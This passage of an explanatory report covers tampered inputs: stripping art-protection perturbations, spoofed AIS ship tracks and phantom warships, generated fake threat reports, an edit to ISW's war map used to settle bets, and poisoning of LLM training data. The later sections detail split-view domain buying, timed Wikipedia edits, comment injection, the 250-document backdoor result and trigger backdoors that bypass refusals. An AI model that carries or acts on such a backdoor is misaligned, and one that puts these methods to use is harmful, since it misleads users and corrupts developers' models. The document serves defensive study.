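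*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) went further by training a program on pictures with and without protection. The program detects the alteration, works out its pattern and removes it, which makes the picture usable for training again, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. Like the retrained WebFace, LightShed uses the protection tool's own output as training material to defeat it.

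An imitator no longer needs to know which tool an artist used to protect a picture. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions as simple as "Denoise the image". This worked in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, including tools against deepfakes and hidden watermarks. In a user study with Mist, another tool against style imitation, the method did significantly better than LightShed. More capable generators removed more of the protection, so pictures altered today will probably become easier to clean as generators improve. The team also used the method to design a sturdier alteration, but the method still removed it.

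Model builders can also strengthen the model instead of altering the pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) does this for the part of an image generator that first compresses a picture into numbers, and reports better resistance to Glaze and Nightshade.

Some newer protections hold up better against known removal methods. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduces AntiPure, which tries to stop people from training a generator to imitate a particular face. After cleaning, generated faces scored 0.55 for resemblance to the real person, a small improvement on the 0.61 scored with an older tool called PhotoGuard. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional models of faces from recognition, and its designers tested it against 49 ways of degrading or cleaning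 the images. With the less visible version of the protection, a recognition model not used in its design matched the face to its owner in about 5 percent of cases on average, and in 15 percent after the most thorough cleaning. Both results concern removal methods that already existed, and a picture posted now may have to withstand methods developed a decade later.

Artists have one advantage over people hiding their faces. A company that detects altered pictures can clean them or discard them, and discarding takes less work when a collection contains billions of pictures. If the company discards an artist's work, the artist has achieved their aim, but a face recognition service that discards a person's altered photographs can still identify that person from an unaltered one.

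## False inputs to ship tracking and other shared intelligence sources

Large ships broadcast their identities and positions by radio, and commercial services combine the broadcasts into a live map of world shipping. Insurers, commodity traders, journalists and governments look at much the same map, so one false message can mislead all of them. As with false labels on harmless apps, someone has to compare the reported position with other evidence, because a better model is little help.

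### How ship tracking works

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) exists to prevent collisions. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires it on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. A transponder broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course every few seconds or minutes, taking the position from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, usually GPS. Warships are exempt, but many broadcast anyway in crowded waters.

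Anyone with an antenna can receive the reports that ships broadcast. Shore stations receive them from up to about 60 miles away, and satellites pick them up from ships in mid-ocean. Companies such as Spire and Orbcomm and websites such as MarineTraffic merge these reports. Some sites accept reports from volunteers and pass them on to other providers.

AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a message sent under a warship's number may not have come from the warship. Customers who check one ship-tracking service against another may only be comparing two copies of the same false record, much as antivirus companies could repeat each other's mistakes through VirusTotal.

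False or missing positions have several causes, which news reports often confuse:

| Method | What happens | Who is misled | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns out the satellite signals and ships lose their positions | Nobody sees a false position, but reports stop | Gaps in many ships' tracks |
| Satellite spoofing | Counterfeit signals make receivers compute a wrong position, which AIS then broadcasts | Crews, nearby ships and subscribers | Many ships jump at once |
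| Forged broadcast | Someone transmits an AIS message with false contents | Nearby ships and subscribers | One ship's track conflicts with images or witnesses |
| Record fed to a website | Someone sends an invented position over the internet | Subscribers only | No satellite receives the message |

### Warships that were somewhere else

In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for that nonprofit and for SkyTruth, describes a harmless case of invented records. Groups of sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although shore stations had supposedly received their signals. The boats were competing in simulated races on a website, and the organiser had fed their imaginary positions to a public AIS site. Real ships nearby would have noticed nothing, but the false positions spread to subscription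 services.

In February 2021, AIS tracks showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish Navy told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the positions were false. The tracks looked genuine to Bergman at first, but he then found a pattern peculiar to the false tracks in AIS data that a ship's display doesn't show. He searched a global database for the same pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) put the total at over 100 warships, from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States.

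Bergman then compared the tracks with radar images from European Space Agency satellites, which cover any point in Europe about every other day and reliably show ships longer than 50 metres. He found usable images for 15 vessels from seven countries. None showed a ship where the suspicious track placed it. When the same vessels were broadcasting normally, the images showed a ship in the right place every time, so the satellites were not missing warships.

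One track put the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship, in the North Sea. The radar image showed two much smaller Norwegian trawlers nearby but not the *Heezen*. Another set of tracks put the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships off the coast of Ireland, where the image showed only sea.

These checks make most of the unconfirmed cases believable too, since the pattern produced no false alarms among the vessels Bergman could check. But his search could find only tracks made the same way as the Swedish ones, so it would have missed a forger who imitated the additional data correctly.

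Bergman did not learn who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Only shore stations, not satellites, had reported the false positions, which suggests that someone was feeding in records rather than broadcasting by radio. The false positions came through several stations, though he had first suspected only one. A station in Gdynia, Poland, had apparently received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, while other false positions came from stations within normal range.

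The motive was also unclear. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, which could have supported Russian complaints of provocation. But two Russian warships seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. Bergman thought someone might have been testing the technique or trying to make people distrust public tracking sites.

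### The false voyage of HMS *Defender*

The British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* arrived in Odessa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. That night, MarineTraffic showed them leaving port and coming within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, according to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. A live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odessa. The false position was roughly 300 km away, according to Euronews (2021).

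The positions had reached MarineTraffic from a receiver near Odessa, which was too far away to pick up the signal of a ship off Sevastopol. So either someone close to the receiver had broadcast messages with false coordinates, or someone had put invented records into its internet feed. Todd Humphreys, an expert on satellite navigation at the University of Texas, thought a broadcast was more likely. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021), he called it easy to "gin up a fake AIS signal" in the destroyer's name. The naval analyst Anders Puck Nielsen, quoted in Romeo Squared (2021), warned against confusing forged broadcasts with the manipulation of websites such as MarineTraffic, which he thought was becoming very common. Bergman found that the false voyage had a similar pattern to the Baltic tracks, which makes invented records somewhat more likely.

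On 29 June, the American destroyer USS *Ross* appeared off Sevastopol in tracking data while it too was moored in Odessa. Goward (2021) pointed out in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship From Odessa* that no other vessels seemed to have been affected. Satellite spoofing is therefore a poor explanation, because counterfeit signals would have moved other ships in the harbour as well.

On 23 June, four days after the false voyage, *Defender* did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit that Russia claims. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which the British Ministry of Defence denied. The destroyer was broadcasting its position for much of the passage. Bergman notes that if it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres, and no webcam could have disproved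 it.

RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, an analysis from a British defence institute, associates AIS spoofing of this kind with Russian electronic warfare but offers only speculation about the motive, which may have been to cause mischief or to build up evidence of hostile intent before the real passage. The timing fits the second motive, but it isn't strong evidence of advance knowledge, because Romeo Squared considered a British passage near Crimea almost mandatory on that tour and anyone following the ship could have predicted one.

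### Ships displaced by satellite interference

Satellite spoofing is far more common than phantom warships, and it can be measured because it moves many ships at once. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 for movements that no ship could make. Their main test predicts each ship's next position and measures how far away the next report places it. Leaving out the corrections for noise, the error is:

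e = d(p + v·Δt, q)

Here p is the ship's last estimated position, v its velocity, Δt the time since then, q the newly reported position, and d the distance between two points on the globe. A ship making 15 knots covers about 1.4 km in three minutes. If its next report puts it 20 km away, e is at least 18.6 km, well over the test's 5 km limit. Other tests flag speeds above 60 knots and positions on land.

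A faulty transponder can also produce such jumps, so the team flagged a ship only if at least 70 percent of its reports over half an hour were implausible, then looked for places where several ships' positions had jumped together. Of the 31 places they found, 13 matched outside evidence of spoofing, nine had a distinctive pattern that nobody seems to have reported before, and nine were inconclusive. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one vessel in 1,000, so heavy traffic alone does not explain the results.

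In the Black Sea, the reported positions of hundreds of ships traced circles. Off Gaza, dozens of ships seemed to jump to an airport in Jordan, often during heavy fighting, presumably because signals meant to confuse drones also reached the ships. In January 2025, the reported positions of ships in the Red Sea jumped onto a straight line near Port Sudan. Anyone tracking those jumps could have warned the crew of the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground there five months later and was stuck for more than five weeks. Before it ran aground, its reported position had shifted onto a line at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place.

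The evidence for spoofing is weaker in the Gulf of Mexico, where the reported positions of almost 200 vessels jumped due north, south, east or west on 31 December 2024. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the jumps to spoofing and found the same ones in a separate set of American data. But corrupted data seems at least as plausible, because the jumps covered thousands of kilometres and each changed only one coordinate.

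Raymaker and colleagues' method would have missed the false voyage of HMS *Defender*, in which the destroyer appeared to travel over water at a reasonable speed with only one companion. The method deliberately discards anomalies that affect a single ship, and a careful forger doesn't produce impossible movements. Bergman's comparison with satellite images can detect such false tracks, but only if a satellite passes overhead at the right time.

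Some ships falsify their own positions. In February 2023 Global Fishing Watch found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels did something similar during their study. The range is wide largely because such ships are hard to identify. Insurers and ports treat a switched-off transponder as a warning sign, so a tanker broadcasts false positions to make its record look ordinary to distant observers, even though people in the harbour can see the ship. This is close to evasion, because the ship's operator changes the input that a sanctions check relies on.

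Detection tools also make mistakes. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which likewise looks for jumps that several ships share, found likely spoofing in the Baltic, the Black Sea and around Murmansk, Moscow and Haifa. But in dense traffic, its filters sometimes failed to remove gaps in the data and sudden jumps back to port.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Interference in the Strait of Hormuz has at times forced crews to steer by eye since at least June 2025, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Stationary ships appear to travel in large circles. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the problem much worse. Humphreys told the magazine he was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that by November, jamming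 was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Official counts of ships passing through the strait give some idea of how incomplete the tracking data has become. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, counted 39 full transits in the week to 7 August, about 4 percent of the prewar level. It labels the figures as AIS-only and lists five vessels as sailing under false flags.

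The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, compares AIS-type tracking with American naval data. On 24 September, JMIC (2026) reported recurring satellite interference in the Gulf, with single-digit daily transits in the tracking data and about 30 in the naval data. On 12 November, it reported single to low double digits a day in the tracking data and about 34 in the naval data. The naval figure of 34 included only transits that the United States had assisted.

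The two sources may define a transit differently, and JMIC doesn't explain the gap. Ships that switched off their transponders to avoid attack probably account for much of it. Even so, an oil trader who used only the tracking data in November could have underestimated traffic by more than half without anyone forging a message.

### Fabricated threat reports

Security companies share written reports about hacking groups, malicious software and newly discovered flaws. Analysts read these reports, and automated systems extract facts from them. In 2021, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tested whether generated reports could fool both the analysts and the systems.

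Researchers further trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then had it continue 56 genuine texts from their first sentences. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 generated ones:

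| | Judged genuine | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts (280 judgments) | 206 | 74 |
| Generated texts (280 judgments) | 220 | 60 |

The professionals were right in 266 of 560 cases, or 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing. They accepted 79 percent of the generated texts and 74 percent of the genuine ones, so they tended to believe whatever they read. However, the researchers had forbidden them to use search engines, and the texts came without the websites or authors that an analyst would normally check. A quick search would have corrected the claim about APT41. But GPT-2 was a small model, and the professionals caught some fakes through language errors that current models rarely make.

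For the second test, the researchers fed a generated text to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers broke into many organisations through a supplier's software. The system extracted phrases such as "clicks an icon" and recorded them as techniques used in the hack. When the researchers queried the database for the techniques, it returned two from genuine reports and two from the generated text, with nothing to distinguish them.

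This was one worked example on the researchers' own machines. They did not measure how often false text gets into such a database, or show that false text caused a defence to fail. But the system did not check whether statements were true.

Weighting sources by credibility is one possible defence. *AuthRank* (2025) does this for language models that answer questions by retrieval. It planted ten false passages for each of five questions in a collection of about 300 excerpts. In one test, the planted passages linked the hacking group Cozy Bear to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia and answered correctly. Most of the other tests had similar results, but one did not. Five questions are too few to establish how well the method works, and it can't help when a trusted source makes the false statement.

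### An edit to a war map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, publishes a map of the front lines in Ukraine that journalists and officials consult. Polymarket, a betting website, used the map to settle bets on the war. By mid-November 2025 the site had nearly 100 such bets open, worth almost $100 million, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

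One bet was on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Under the rules, as copied in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the bet paid out if ISW's map shaded any part of a single intersection red before the deadline, and no later change to the map could reverse that.

404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that someone had edited a map of the war to show a Russian advance in a town where Ukrainian forces were still fighting. A Polymarket bet on Russia capturing the town paid out, and the red shading that marked the advance then disappeared. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that gamblers had put $1.3 million into the market, and that a few who had bet on a Russian capture stood to make up to 33,000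 percent, or $33,000 on a stake of $100.

In a statement on 17 November, ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map during the night of 15 to 16 November, Washington time. It apologised and said staff had removed the edit before the next day's work began. It did not mention betting or say who had made the edit. The day after the statement, ISW removed the name of one of its map researchers from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW would not confirm this.

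No published evidence shows that the person who made the edit placed a bet or received money for it. The reported times also conflict. 404 Media puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and most of a day before the night ISW named. Some gamblers also suspected an October change to the map at Kupiansk, because rival maps did not show the same Russian advance. This difference between maps is weak evidence of manipulation, since honest mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line.

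ISW told 404 Media that it strongly objected to the use of its maps for betting. It also began adding a note to the map while staff were editing it, and another once the day's version was final. The notes help readers who are willing to wait for the final version, but under the rules of the Myrnohrad bet, a few minutes of red shading would still have been enough to settle it. If the rules had required a second, independent map to show the same advance, a gambler could not have profited from the edit unless the second map had copied the first.

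## Planting text and images in the training data of large models

ISW removed the false shading from its map, but corrections did not count under the rules of the Myrnohrad bet. A false edit can also outlast its correction in training data. Developers of large language models copy text from the web, and their copy keeps what a page contained when they copied it, even if somebody corrects the page an hour later.

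Developers use this text for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. They then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, a stage called post-training. Pretraining takes billions or trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could check by hand, so an attacker has a fair chance of going unnoticed. The attacker still has to get enough material into the data to affect the model.

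### Buying the addresses behind old pictures

Models that match images to text learn from collections of captioned pictures, the largest of which contain billions. Storing and distributing so many pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so their makers usually publish only a list of links and captions. Anyone training on a collection downloads the pictures from their original websites, sometimes years later.

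Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some websites linked in published image datasets no longer have an owner. When someone stops paying for a domain name, anyone else can rent it and put a new picture at the old link, while the caption in the dataset stays the same. They call this split-view poisoning because the person training a model downloads something different from what the dataset's maker saw.

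In August 2022 they checked which abandoned domains were for sale:

| Collection | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
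| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60. Older collections are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it that same day for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year gathering the links, long enough for some of the early ones to expire.

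Carlini and colleagues showed that far smaller shares than these are enough. Because an attacker can't change the captions, the researchers looked for links whose captions already suited their purpose and replaced 1,000 of the images in a local copy, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M. A model trained on the altered data put a chosen image into the wrong category 60 percent of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless image as obscene succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

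To test whether anyone still downloads them, the team bought six abandoned domains from each of ten old collections and logged every request, replying only with an error message. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. In CC-3M, one domain had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was a domain trader showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that served at least one altered picture, so they could have missed a small attack.

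### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to copy the live site in bulk. It publishes snapshots instead, and developers train on those. The English edition makes a snapshot twice a month, and each one takes nearly a day. Several programs work through the articles in a fixed order and at about the same speed each time, so the previous snapshot can be used to estimate when the next one will reach a particular article. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that time to within about half an hour.

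Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the snapshot only has to last until the program copies the article. Volunteers can later correct the article but not the snapshot. An attacker who edits too early risks a volunteer removing the edit before it is copied, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot.

The team studied 18 months of edit histories and made no edits themselves. About a third of corrections took more than an hour. The team calculated that with the best timing, 6.5 percent of false edits would get into an English snapshot. In 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict.

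The 6.5 percent is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt, which is how it is sometimes read. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to vandalise every article, but someone who cares about a single article can try again at the next snapshot.

### Recorded hashes and delayed snapshots

The maker of an image dataset can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every original image. The download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the makers of six datasets published hashes. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the warning still had no hashes.

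The check also discards pictures that websites have changed for harmless reasons. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise altered the other 1.8 million, and a strict check would discard them all. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it. Developers who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave the strict check off.

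For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole day. They estimate that this would protect about 90 percent of articles, since volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Neither change helps against a false statement that no volunteer notices.

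Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because they have no trusted original and their owners change them for many legitimate reasons. A developer could accept a claim only if many websites repeat it, but an attacker could get around this by planting the claim on many websites.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

About 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Only 0.067 percent come from Wikipedia. Two other well-known collections are drawn entirely from Common Crawl, so a page planted there could reach the models of many developers.

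Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how someone could plant text in pretraining data by posting comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages with short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3 and measured how many survived each stage.

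| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| **All stages together** | **0.13%** |

The filters evaluate whole pages, so a false comment can pass because the article above it is good. This may be why the pass rate did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed the filters.

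Planting text in 0.13 percent of Common Crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has comments. The 3.4 percent is probably too high as well. In a larger count, only 23 percent of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the 0.13 percent would fall to about 0.03 percent, before moderators or spam filters removed any comments.

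An attacker can pay to have text appear in advertisements on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. The text was missing because the advertisements load from other servers after the page does. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, the extracted text did not include the advertisers' text.

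Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, this removed most crude backdoors but left most propaganda in place. Only about 1 percent of planted gibberish survived the rewriting, and a trigger phrase attached to harmful answers survived in 7 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent of claims that one company was better than another.

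### What the comments did to the models

Graf and colleagues next trained models of five sizes on data containing claims that Citroën was better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, or Pfizer better than Moderna. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about 50 percent of the time. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models, which had 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

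| Model | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The larger model absorbed more from the lowest dose, but post-training removed most of the effect. The two or three percentage points that remained could be noise, since the team used only 20 test sentences for each pair of companies. The team had also written these claims as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. When it wrote them as ordinary text, the largest model showed no effect after post-training, even at the highest dose. So a comment can get into the training data, but there is little evidence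 that it changes the opinions a finished chatbot gives.

Even the lowest dose would take a lot of work. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 0.13 percent, the attacker would have to try more than 7 million pages, about 250,000 of which would have comments. Graf and colleagues give a much lower estimate, 100,000 to 1 million pages, because they assume that 250 poisoned pages are enough. The 250-page figure comes from an experiment with a different kind of poison and much longer documents.

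Developers could block this route by removing comments before training, or by filtering them separately from the article. They could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. WordPress, a program for running websites, handles comments on 85 percent of the pages that have them, so stricter default settings there could protect a large part of the web.

### The 250-document result

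The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the largest poisoning experiment of its time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the keyword, then several hundred random tokens.

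The team measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the keyword raises the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, a reader can see that the text has deteriorated.

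Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. By the end of training with 250, the keyword planted in the poisoned documents raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200. Without the keyword, the models wrote normally.

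Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The difference becomes enormous as models grow, because developers normally give larger models more text. The standard amount in this study was 20 tokens per parameter, though the team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a model with N parameters and the standard amount of text, 250 of them make up this share of the data:

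(250 × 1,680) / (20 × N)

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Anthropic's charts show that the smallest model was the least affected by 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Another likely reason is that the keyword hardly ever appears in clean text, so the model has almost no examples from which to learn a different response to it.

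In a second experiment, the team took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to respond to a trigger by switching from English to German instead of producing gibberish. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

The number needed is not always 250, though. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 80 percent success took 20 to 90 examples, depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights.

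The figure is also the number of documents that must reach the model, and the team put them there directly. Someone posting on the web would first have to get them past the filters, which can easily catch several hundred random tokens, as the rewriting test showed. Anthropic similarly says that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data. Anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

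Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but the team compared only three mixtures and could not explain the pattern. In fine-tuning, a backdoor planted at the start almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. A developer can't rely on this, because poison scattered across the web will probably appear throughout the training data, including near the end.

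Partition voting works for small classifiers but is impractical for large language models. A developer would have to train at least 500 separate models to guarantee that 250 planted documents could not change an answer.

### Damage to the whole model

A backdoor leaves most of a model's answers alone. An attacker may instead want to make the model worse at everything, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how that kind of damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or unexpected switches into French, then measured perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

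Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and the exponent a are fitted to the results. Doubling the poisoned share doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

In theory, the exponent a should be 2. A well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, where a small push sideways hardly raises it. If the poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the error rises in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues proved that this generally happens when training responds smoothly to poison. In their language models, however, the exponent was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training.

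They explain such exponents with a simplified model that estimates many separate quantities from examples. A few of the examples have extremely large values, and the chance of a value above t is t^(−q), so a small q means more extreme values. To limit the harm from poison, the learner cuts every value down to a maximum, τ. A high maximum preserves more genuine information but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best choice of τ depends on how much data there is:

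| | Few examples for each quantity | Plenty of examples for each quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at a given τ | K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ² | (A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)² |
| Damage at the best τ, proportional to | ε^(q/(q+2)) | ε^(2−2/q) |
| The same, if q = 2 | √ε | ε |

K, A, B and this C are constants. When examples are scarce, most quantities receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can ruin the estimate it affects. When examples are plentiful, every quantity receives a little poison, diluted by a lot of clean data. If q is 2, removing 99 percent of the poison reduces the damage by 90 percent in the first case and by 99 percent in the second.

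Simulations of the simplified model confirmed both exponents. Applying the exponents to language models requires further assumptions, which Halder and colleagues say they have not established. They also did not test very small amounts of poison.

These findings are compatible with the 250-document result because Souly and colleagues measured what a model writes after the trigger, while Halder and colleagues measured how well it predicts text that does not contain the trigger. Halder and colleagues' models may also have learned a backdoor, since their poisoned examples contained a trigger, but the published measurements would not show it.

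If an attacker can poison only a fixed number k of the D training tokens, ε is k/D and the general damage is about C·(k/D)ᵃ. This damage shrinks as the dataset grows, unless C grows fast enough to compensate. C did increase with model size in these experiments, so the decline may be slower than the formula suggests. But a backdoor can still work perfectly when only 0.00016 percent of the data is poisoned, an amount that would probably do no measurable general damage.

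### Larger models, harmful behaviour and post-training

Nobody has published a test of the 250-document result on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would contribute about one token in every 24 million. Nothing in the trend up to 13 billion suggests that the attack would fail at that size, but the model would be far larger than any tested, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

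Backdoors that trigger harmful behaviour, such as answering dangerous questions, are harder to study than those that trigger gibberish. A model that has only been through pretraining will often continue a harmful text with or without the trigger, so researchers can't tell whether the backdoor exists until post-training has taught the model to refuse. Every experiment would therefore require both pretraining and post-training.

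Souly and colleagues therefore planted this backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. An attacker could plant such examples by infiltrating the contractors or outside sources that supply fine-tuning data, but it is unclear how easy that would be.

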